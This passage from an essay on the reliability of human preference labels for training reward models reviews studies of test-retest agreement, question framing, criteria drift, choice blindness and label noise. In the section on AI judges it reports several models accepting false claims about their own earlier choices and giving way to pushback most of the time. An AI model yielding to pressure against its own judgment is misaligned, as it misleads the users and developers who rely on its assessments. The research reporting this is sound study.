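To see what this implies for a few labels, suppose that each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability p, and that errors on the two occasions are independent. Her two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

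p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution above one half is p = 0.8. Each label is right four times out of five, and the probability that three labels are all correct is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the new hire's marks were equally reliable, there would be a nearly 50% chance that at least one was wrong, and nobody would know which. The table shows the same calculation for weak and strong preferences.

| First answer | Same preference after three days | Implied chance that one label is right | Implied chance that three are all right |
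|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| All comparisons | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and comparisons from only ten people are not fully independent. The difference between slight and strong preferences is in the expected direction but could be chance. The researchers still relied on it when they chose to test their reward model only on strong preferences.

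The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that there is a right answer for each label to match. The same 68% agreement could arise if people have a firm preference on 36% of the questions and always report it, but have no preference on the other 64% and pick one of the two options at random. Half of the random picks would agree by chance, so the overall agreement would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. The chance that three labels all express a preference the person holds would then be 0.36³, or about 5%.

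Assuming that a person's two judgments are independent is also generous. People may remember what they chose three days earlier, or misread the same sentence in the same way twice. Either would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. The researchers had also picked pairs whose answers differed substantially, which probably made them easier to judge than a typical pair. However, someone who preferred one answer at first and later called the two about the same would count as having changed, which lowers agreement even though the change is milder than a reversal.

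Asking each question many times would help separate the two readings. If everyone has a preference and reports it with 80% accuracy, each question should get the same answer about 80% of the time. If people have firm views on some questions and none on others, some questions should get the same answer every time, and answers to the others should split about evenly.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

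*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants were judging people rather than AI output, but such choices are increasingly used to teach AI systems moral preferences. They answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared repeatedly, with the patients and their features in a different order.

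The larger experiment had 52 participants and repeated three easy questions, on which almost everyone agreed, and three controversial ones. People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the easy questions and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones, where individuals ranged from 50%, or chance, to 100%. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer. This spread doesn't match a single error rate for everyone and every question, so the simple model behind p = 0.8 is probably wrong in detail.

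Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in which 404 participants completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when the patients presented harder trade-offs.

These figures are much higher than the 68% in the memory study, but they measure how often a person gives her usual answer, not how often she gives the same answer on two occasions. By the same formula as before, a person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will agree with herself on only 68% of pairs of occasions, so the hardest kidney questions may be about as unstable as the judgments about AI memory. The kidney measure is also fairly high even for random answers. Someone who answered a question ten times by tossing a coin would appear to give her "usual" answer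 about 62% of the time, because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

These experiments provide better evidence against carelessness than the PRISM ratings do. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change less than 2% of their choices on the repeated questions. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds on one controversial question, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. People seem to have given different answers to the same question because it was hard.

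Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer a participant's scores for the two patients, the less stable the choice tended to be. The ordinary choice model also predicts this pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that people lacked preferences. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case they could pick either one without changing their minds.

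Close calls are a problem for anyone learning from a few examples because they are the most informative judgments and also the least likely to be repeated. When the new hire says that a negotiator who makes ten different offers is versatile, her answer reveals almost nothing about where she draws the line, because the case is obvious. Her answer about a negotiator who changes one small item would reveal much more, but she is least likely to repeat that one.

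### A change of mind or noise?

Unstable answers make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by whether they answered repeated questions consistently and whether models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. They then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher, depending on the type of model, for people who were unstable in both respects than for people stable in both.

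Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random slips. But if people slip at a constant rate, predictions should be as accurate after a week as after a day. For the least stable group, prediction errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, so how these people decided seems to have changed during the study.

Other comparisons between sessions also suggest a shift, though a smaller one than the raw figures suggest. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and found that two such models agreed on about 80% of possible questions. Models of two different people agreed on about 74%, but those were fitted to all of each person's sessions. Because models fitted to less data disagree more, the gap between 74% and 80% understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other. Even if someone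 had followed a fixed rule perfectly, their session models would have agreed only 88% or 89% of the time.

Whether an AI should follow such a shift depends on its cause. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their early answers the better guide. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely's account of experience suggests, and then the later answers would be better. Another 153 participants, the least stable group, kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. They could have been answering haphazardly or considering each case afresh.

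Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, however many sessions a researcher collects, because they don't show why a person's choice changed. Suppose the new hire marks a firm negotiator "no" on Monday and "yes" on Thursday. Her recorded answers would be the same whether she had realised that an agent can hold out on salary and still be flexible about everything else, or was just less patient on Thursday.

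If someone changes a judgment after thinking it over, the change should last and extend to similar negotiations. Those signs help, but tiredness can also last through a session and affect every similar judgment in it. Asking for a reason is more informative, which is why Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect explanations as well as choices. The new hire already gives a short reason with each mark. If Thursday's reason mentions a distinction that Monday's did not, her designer has some grounds for following the later mark.

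If the designer treats a real change of mind as noise and averages the user's two marks, the agent will follow a standard that the user held on neither day. If the designer treats noise as a change of mind, the agent will change its behaviour whenever a passing mood affects her marks.

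## Whether the form of the question changes the answer

A person's answers can change because time has passed or because someone asked in a different way. The reworded harm requests couldn't isolate the second cause, because the two versions may have described slightly different requests. A cleaner test keeps the options the same and changes only how researchers ask about them.

### Two ways to judge a drive

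Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran this test with a simple computer game in which a van moves around a grid of streets. Each move normally subtracts a point, driving over a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50 and ends the game. Participants learned the rules by playing. They then compared pairs of short drives, mostly three moves long, and chose between the two.

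Suppose the van starts six moves from its destination. In drive A it goes three moves the wrong way and collects a coin on the last move. In drive B it goes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

One way to judge a drive is by its *partial return*, the sum of the points earned during it, written Σ. Drive A earns −3 + 1 = −2 and drive B earns −3. The partial return model puts these totals into the usual choice equation:

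P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ(A) − Σ(B))))

The gap is one point, so a person who follows this model picks A 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compared their robot and Atari clips this way, and most later RLHF work has kept the assumption.

Another way is to ask how much the driver's choices cost compared with perfect driving. This is the drive's *regret*:

regret = V(start) − (Σ + V(end))

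Here V is the most points a perfect driver could still earn from a given place. From the start, V is 50 − 6 = 44. Drive A leaves the van nine moves away, where V is 41, so its regret is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5. Drive B leaves it three moves away, where V is 47, so its regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0. Lower regret is better, so the regret model reverses the subtraction:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

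A person who follows this model picks A less than 1% of the time, so the two models predict opposite choices from the same rules and points.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson if an engineer assumes the wrong model of how a person chooses. Suppose she picks drive B over drive A because B shows better driving, but the engineer assumes that she added up the points. Both drives have three moves, and only A has a coin, so the engineer's program would infer that she dislikes coins.

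### Three attempts to change the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to move people towards each model. The table shows how often people chose the drive that the target model ranks higher. Each control group answered without the intervention.

| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention, control) | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
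| Showing the figures | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

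In the first experiment, participants saw each drive's partial return or regret beside it. Nobody told them to use these figures, and every group answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?" Agreement with the target model still rose by 20 to 27 percentage points.

In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised choosing by it, and got feedback on whether their choices were correct. The question changed too. The partial return group had to say which path had "the highest score so far", which isn't a question about preference. A quarter of their answers still didn't match, which is more surprising.

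Training on regret did not carry over to a new game with a spaceship and different points. The researchers suspect fatigue, since these participants reported more difficulty focusing than those trained on partial return. The control group's answers also matched the regret model 73% of the time without any training, which left less room for improvement.

The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people about ten points towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging the decisions.

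Rewording the question also failed in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers tried one question meant to focus people on the decisions and another meant to focus them on both the decisions and where the van ended up. Neither significantly shifted people's answers in the intended direction, and the second unintentionally made them fit the regret model better.

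The rewording results are the most relevant to a system that asks for a few examples, but they are also the least certain. Each group had only nine people, and the test of agreement treated their roughly 440 answers as independent. The researchers also excluded 33 of 60 people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from each of two groups but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

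The interventions usually helped a program learn a reward that produced good driving, but training on partial return did not help, probably because too few comparisons included a drive that reached the destination early. When two drives have the same number of moves, adding a point to every move raises both totals equally, so the comparison can't show whether moving loses points or earns them, and an agent rewarded for moving might never stop. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with drives that finished early improved the results.

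### Is there a fixed reward underneath?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hold that their interventions changed how each person used their reward to answer, but not the reward itself. The game shows how this is possible. Someone can say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying the ticket was a mistake, without having changed her mind about money. Procedure invariance requires people to rank options the same way only when the questions are equivalent, and questions about "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" are not equivalent.

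They also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people the rules better. If so, each group's answers should have fitted both models better, but each group generally moved towards its own target.

Someone who thinks people construct preferences can reply that if the question determines which drive people judge better, the fixed reward is an assumption. The first experiment supports this reply best, because the question stayed the same, yet people who saw partial returns paid much less attention to where a drive left the van. They may have inferred from the figures what "better" was supposed to mean, in which case the display helped create the standard they applied.

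The experiment can't settle this dispute, because the researchers assigned the reward. Participants learned that a coin was worth one point, and the researchers excluded those who hadn't understood the rules. The experiment therefore can't show that people already have a fixed reward in mind when they judge an essay or a negotiation.

It does show that a fixed reward isn't enough to determine a preference. Even people who know exactly what everything is worth need a rule for turning those values into a choice, and the way a question is asked can affect which rule they use. People also agree with some rules more than others. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants trained on regret rated their agreement with their rule at 6.3 on average, compared with 4.2 for those trained on partial return. The second group seems to have applied a rule it only partly agreed with.

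Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude from earlier research that human judgments in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. For the new hire, both the reward and the rule are unknown. Suppose Alice keeps demanding the hat and all three balls until Bob gives in on the last turn. The result is excellent, but the tactic would usually have ended in no deal. If the new hire marks this negotiation yes, we can't tell whether she approves of the result or the bargaining.

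### Scores and comparisons

People who judge AI output usually either score each response or choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared these formats on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca, an early language model. Some annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and others compared the two responses in a pair and could call them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which response scored higher.

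The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs, but they picked opposite winners in only 14%. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner.

The ratings and the comparisons also came from different people, 13 annotators for each, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured this for comparisons by checking one annotator against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the two formats agree about 63% of the time (40.6% + 45%/2). Verdicts pooled from several people should agree with each other somewhat more than one person agrees with a group, so format may still have an effect, but these data don't establish a large one.

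Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their preference only 68% of the time when asked again in the same format three days later. To separate the effect of format from this inconsistency, researchers would need the same annotators to answer in each format twice.

Bansal and colleagues did use a single judge when they replaced the people with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its ratings and comparisons gave different results for 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Again, most of these were ties in one format, and only 9% were reversals. As the range view predicts, both the people and the AI judge saw less difference between responses when the two formats gave opposite winners than when they gave the same one.

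The format also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on the AI's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with another model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5.0. A system can therefore look better when it is tested in the same format as its training data, which is a practical case of the problem with held-out accuracy.

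Later work has focused on AI judges, which matter here because few-shot preference specification uses a language model to judge the agent. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the response that a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The researchers had no objective measure of quality for these questions, so the rewriting may have improved some responses.

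In a second test, both responses followed all the formatting instructions and the judge only had to check this, so the correct answer was a tie. When judges scored the responses separately, the scores were equal for 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the responses directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it.

Scoring isn't simply the better method, however, because a judge can avoid being distracted by style and still be useless, for example by giving everything a 7. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons of writing style matched a human ranking better than its separate scores did, with a correlation of 0.79 for the comparisons and 0.61 for the scores. Comparisons seem to make a judge more sensitive to small differences, including ones that shouldn't matter.

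Recent evidence from people is only suggestive. In *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), assessors who compared whole answers from two research systems strongly preferred one system. In a second batch, the assessors first listed key facts from source documents, and the other system did better. But the second batch also covered different topics, and its result was statistically inconclusive.

### One at a time or side by side

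Scoring and comparing differ in the kind of answer a person gives and in whether she sees an alternative. In the gambling experiments, people gave two kinds of answer, a choice and a price, and some chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) shows that seeing an alternative can by itself reverse a preference.

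In one study, participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

That study also changed the kind of answer participants gave, but another study kept it the same. Participants said how much they would pay a programmer who knew a specialised computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in that language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9.

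| Candidate | Average salary, seen together | Average salary, seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee and colleagues explain this with the *evaluability hypothesis*. Most students know that 4.9 out of 5 is excellent, but few know whether 70 programs is a lot. A feature that is hard to judge alone therefore counts for more when people can compare it with something.

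People should sometimes, but not always, compare options before judging them. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set containing those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. This looks like a mistake, since the owner of the larger set could throw the broken pieces away. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) reports a replication of three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. It again found that people judging separately preferred the option with less, but found weaker support for the opposite preference when people saw both.

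People may compare several options when they choose, but they usually live with only one. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari et al., 2021) repeated a study in which people imagined selling different numbers of copies of a book. People who saw several sales figures together predicted larger differences in happiness between them than appeared in the answers of people who each saw only one figure. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the overall result as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. If the effect is real, comparing options can reveal a difference that matters to a person, but it can also make her care about a difference that won't matter once she has chosen.

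### Four ways to describe a negotiator

The new hire could specify her negotiator by scoring samples, ranking them, correcting them or writing her own. Each would convey different information, even if what she wanted stayed the same.

A score from 1 to 10 would show how versatile the new hire found each negotiation, which her yes-or-no marks can't. But she would have to decide what a 6 means. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people who rated simulated robots often gave different ratings to performances that earned about the same reward. Scoring samples one at a time would also favour whatever is easy to judge without a comparison. If Alice changes her offer four times but makes one rude remark, the rudeness may affect the score most, because the new hire doesn't know whether four changes is a lot.

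Ranking that sample against a polite negotiation with two changes would make the number of changes easier to judge and remove the need for a scale. However, a ranking doesn't show whether even the best sample is good enough, and it can turn a trivial difference in tone into a preference. Comparing larger groups may help. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts used one tool to compare groups of robot behaviours and another to compare pairs. With equal time, the group tool produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions.

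If the new hire corrected a sample instead, she could show exactly where Alice went wrong. Suppose Alice repeats her demand for the hat and three balls, and the new hire changes the second demand to the hat and two balls. As *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains, an engineer can treat the edited version as preferred to the original. But the original may have anchored the new hire. She made Alice slightly less greedy, and might never have thought of having Alice offer Bob the hat.

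A demonstration would avoid that anchor, because she would write the whole negotiation herself. Each example could also convey more, because an engineer can treat her version as better than many others, as DITTO did with people's emails.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons can narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections can. This is because comparisons can rank any two behaviours, while the other formats only relate behaviours that begin from the same situation. For example, a comparison could show the agent whether a generous deal with valuable items is better than a tough one with poor items. The new hire will supply only three comparisons, so this advantage may not apply.

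The advantage of demonstrations depends on the user showing the best negotiation she can imagine. If she wants an agent because she bargains badly, her demonstrations may teach it to bargain badly too.

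## Whether giving examples changes what the user wants

When a user scores, ranks or corrects samples she didn't write, both reading and marking them may change her idea of what she wants. People who grade AI output often revise their standards partway through, and other experiments suggest that people can come to prefer an option because they believe they chose it.

### Standards that change during grading

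A developer who wants to check thousands of a language model's outputs has to tell the checking program what counts as good. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers do this. The developer lists criteria and grades a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the automatic tests that best match her grades. Nine developers tried it on a task where a language model extracted names, such as Nike, from tweets.

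The developers needed criteria before they could grade, but they worked out many of them by grading. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*, a change in a person's standards that comes from judging examples. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any output with an extracted name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

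One participant admitted that they had twice given a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, because they wanted to match their earlier grades. The students in Ariely and colleagues' study may have done something similar when they kept later prices in line with an arbitrary first one.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the developers had graded for longer, because the criteria depended on the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. One session with nine people can't show whether they are right. The researchers had also supplied the task, so the developers had little reason to hold a view about names in tweets beforehand. Someone who has negotiated salaries for years may change their criteria less when grading examples of salary negotiation.

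### Discovery or fitting

Criteria drift is harmless if the samples remind people of things they already cared about, but more worrying if people adapt their standards to whatever they happen to see. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for both effects. They studied five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as one for advice on losing weight, then read three AI answers to each request and revised the criteria.

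Some of the revisions seem to reveal preferences the user already had. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added that an answer should not include either. The dietitian had probably disapproved of these diets for years and hadn't thought to rule them out.

Other revisions look more like fitting the criteria to the answers people had seen. Before seeing the answers, neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. One dietitian, for example, wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. The experts' and other users' criteria also became more alike, because both groups borrowed from the same answers. When five language models did the same exercise, their criteria drew even more on the answers, and they added none for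 things the answers had left out.

Borrowing doesn't prove that a preference is new. A dietitian who has always disliked dense text may not think to mention it until she sees a well-organised page. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change was real drift and how much was a response to these particular answers, but they can't tell from their design because everyone in a field read the same answers. If half had read answers without bullet points, the researchers could have checked whether those participants still asked for them. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and, if there is money for it, review the outputs later.

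*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) measures a similar problem. Its method starts with a rubric, a list of criteria for judging a piece of work, and refines it using experts' comments. The researchers compared the result with a reference rubric in six fields. Refinement mainly helped the rubric cover more of the reference criteria, but in some fields it also added more criteria that didn't belong. Overall agreement improved in four of the six. Discovery should increase coverage, while fitting should add criteria that don't belong. The new hire has no reference rubric for negotiators, so if she adds a criterion halfway through her samples, nobody can check whether it came from discovery or fitting.

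Some designers accept drift and build tools around it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) lets users write a rubric, apply it to a piece of writing and revise it as they go. It also scores the rubric against a "rubric of rubrics" and suggests improvements. In an experiment with 36 people, users produced better rubrics with it than with simpler tools, and felt it matched their judgment better. But a rubric can become clearer and more complete while moving away from what its author first cared about. People who have just accepted a tool's suggestions are also likely to feel that the tool matches their judgment.

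### Explaining a choice one did not make

Psychologists can test more directly how firmly people hold a choice by secretly swapping what they chose. In the best-known experiments, people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter uses a card trick to hand them the other one and asks why they chose it. Most people don't notice the swap and give reasons anyway, which is called *choice blindness*. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) found the same effect among supermarket shoppers who tasted jam and smelled tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

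Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing the kind of work that trains reward models. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and clicked the one they thought was better. After half of the pairs, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The pages didn't label the response A or B or show the other response.

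The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 workers objected to none. One worker was given two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

That example is not typical. Wu had language models sort the workers' reasons by which response they described, and checked the results by hand.

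| What the worker's reason referred to | Swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9.0%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the worker had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that only the chosen response gave |
| The response shown in its place | 42 (21.0%) | Praise for a list of steps that only the substitute contained |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

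### What a missed swap can show

Wu takes these results as evidence that how a preference is elicited helps construct it. The 91% figure makes this case look stronger than it is. Workers counted as noticing the swap only if they wrote that the response was not the one they had selected. Those who only criticised the response counted as missing the swap, even though it would be odd to criticise a response they had chosen.

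The workers' reasons are better evidence, but they are mixed. In 69 of the 182 unreported swaps, or 38%, the worker described the response they had originally chosen. These workers seem to have remembered what they liked and may barely have read the page. The worker clearly adopted the substitute in only 42 of the reasons, or 23%. The other 71 were too vague to show anything.

Trust in the page could explain many of the missed swaps. Websites rarely misreport which button someone has pressed, and a worker who suspects a fault may prefer to finish the task rather than object. Forty percent of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps by the end, and nine who had not objected to any swap later described what had happened.

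Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar gap in an experiment with faces in Singapore. Participants reported only 16.9% of swaps at the time. When the researchers later said that some people had seen swapped faces and others had not, 81% placed themselves in the group with swaps. Some were probably guessing, and because everyone had seen swaps, the study could not measure how often people would wrongly say they had.

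The design of the screen may matter too. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, gave 37 students a button marked "I actually prefer the other face", and the students used it on 62.8% of swaps. Based on their pilot, the researchers expected a high rate with these faces, so the button may not explain the whole difference.

This experiment also tested memory by asking students, about 15 minutes after they chose, to tell a face they had seen from a similar new one. They were right 89.1% of the time after missed swaps and 88.9% of the time on ordinary trials, so failing to look at the faces doesn't explain why they missed the swaps. But when the researchers asked whether they had chosen the face they recognised, students were right only 43.6% of the time after missed swaps, compared with 78.1% on ordinary trials. The swap may have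 given students a false memory of their choice, or they may have missed the swap because they had already forgotten their choice. The comparison with ordinary trials can't settle this, because on those trials the screen had reminded students of their true choice.

A person can also have a preference too weak to defend. Wu's workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, when random clicking would give 50%. Many of the pairs were probably close, and few people would remember for long which of two mediocre answers to a stranger's question they had found slightly better. For the same reason, the new hire might not notice if her choice between two similar negotiations were switched, yet might object at once if the page listed her as approving of an agent that insulted her manager.

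### AI judges and reversed labels

AI judges can also be misled about their own choices. Wu tested fifteen, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and other older models, on 200 pairs of responses. Each judge chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

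The judges could catch the error by rereading their first answers, which were still in the conversation. When those answers gave only a choice, without reasons, four judges accepted the false statement significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still caught nearly every error.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the judges which response they had chosen, but said the other was much better and they should reconsider. Among the thirteen judges with valid results, the median judge gave way 91.4% of the time. This would be a serious fault in an independent grader. A judge that applies one user's taste should usually give way when she corrects it, but a judge this compliant can't warn her that her correction contradicts her own examples.

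If people and AI judges can both accept a false record, wrong labels may survive in training data. Wu therefore measured how much damage such labels do. Wu took 160,800 pairs of responses that people had already compared, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained reward models of two sizes on the result. The table gives the figures for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy on unseen pairs | Unseen pairs on which the model's preference changed |
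|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

As more labels were wrong, accuracy barely changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank quickly. The gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

The choice model shows why the two measures give different results. Suppose response A scores two units above response B, so that people choose A 88% of the time. If 30% of the labels are reversed, the share of labels favouring A falls to 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%. A model fitted to those labels will estimate the gap at about 0.6 units instead of 2. A still scores higher, so a test that only checks which response scores higher won't detect the error.

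If a system picks the highest-scoring response, a smaller gap does no harm unless it comes with a change in the order of some pairs. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%. The model trained on half-reversed labels was bound to fail, because those labels gave it nothing to learn. But the scores it gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so anyone who couldn't compare it with the model trained on the original labels would have thought it was working.

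The 91% figure doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. Wu swapped the responses after the workers had clicked, so the clicks still recorded their real choices. Ordinary annotation doesn't involve secret swaps either.

The experiment also understates how much errors harm short specifications. With 160,800 labels, the correct ones can outweigh random errors, but if one of the new hire's three marks is wrong, only two remain to outweigh it. People contradict themselves most often on close pairs, so errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal nearly vanished, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

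### Coming to prefer the rejected option

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people who miss a swap go back to their original preference the next time they choose. If they did, missing the swap would matter less. Forty people chose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter secretly swapped three of each person's choices. Participants explained these choices and three unswapped ones, and rated both faces in each pair. They then chose from all the pairs again, without any swaps.

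| First round | Chose the same face in the second round |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap, noticed or not | 56.6% |
| Swap that the participant noticed | 82.5% |
| Swap that the participant missed | 43.8% |

After missing a swap, people chose the face they had first rejected more often than the one they had first chosen. This result could exaggerate the effect if people with weaker preferences were more likely to miss the swap. Comparing all the swapped pairs with the unswapped ones avoids this problem, because the experimenter swapped pairs at random. The difference is still 37 percentage points.

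Participants had also looked at the rejected face for longer when it replaced their choice, and people tend to like what they have seen more of. In a second experiment, one group went through swaps as before, and another looked at the rejected face for ten seconds with no pretence that they had chosen it. The second group repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% after swaps. Longer viewing therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, although with 20 people in each group the difference was only just significant.

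The swap also solves a problem with older studies, in which people rated some options, chose between two of them and rated them again. Ratings are noisy, and a choice reveals which option a person really prefers, so the second ratings can appear to move towards the choice even if choosing changed nothing. Chen and Risen collected both ratings before the choice and found the same movement. When an experimenter decides at random what people believe they chose, their existing preferences can't produce the difference.

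A defender of inherent preferences could reply that people had no real preference between the faces. Johansson and colleagues answer that people with no preference would not have repeated 93% of their unswapped choices. This answer is good but incomplete, because participants had also explained those choices, and explaining a choice may strengthen it.

Taya and colleagues can separate these effects because their participants made some choices without explaining them. Later the same day, participants rated every face. They rated chosen faces above rejected ones by 0.68 standard deviations of their own ratings for choices they had not explained, 0.91 for real choices they had explained, and 0.38 for swapped ones. Swaps weakened people's preferences but, on average, didn't reverse them. Explaining a real choice strengthened the preference, although the extra time spent looking at the face may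 have helped. The new hire writes a reason with every mark, and doing so may strengthen the preferences her marks are supposed to record.

About two weeks later, 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again online. The three gaps were now 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, and did not differ significantly. The changes had faded, as did most of the shifts in Simon and colleagues' job study.

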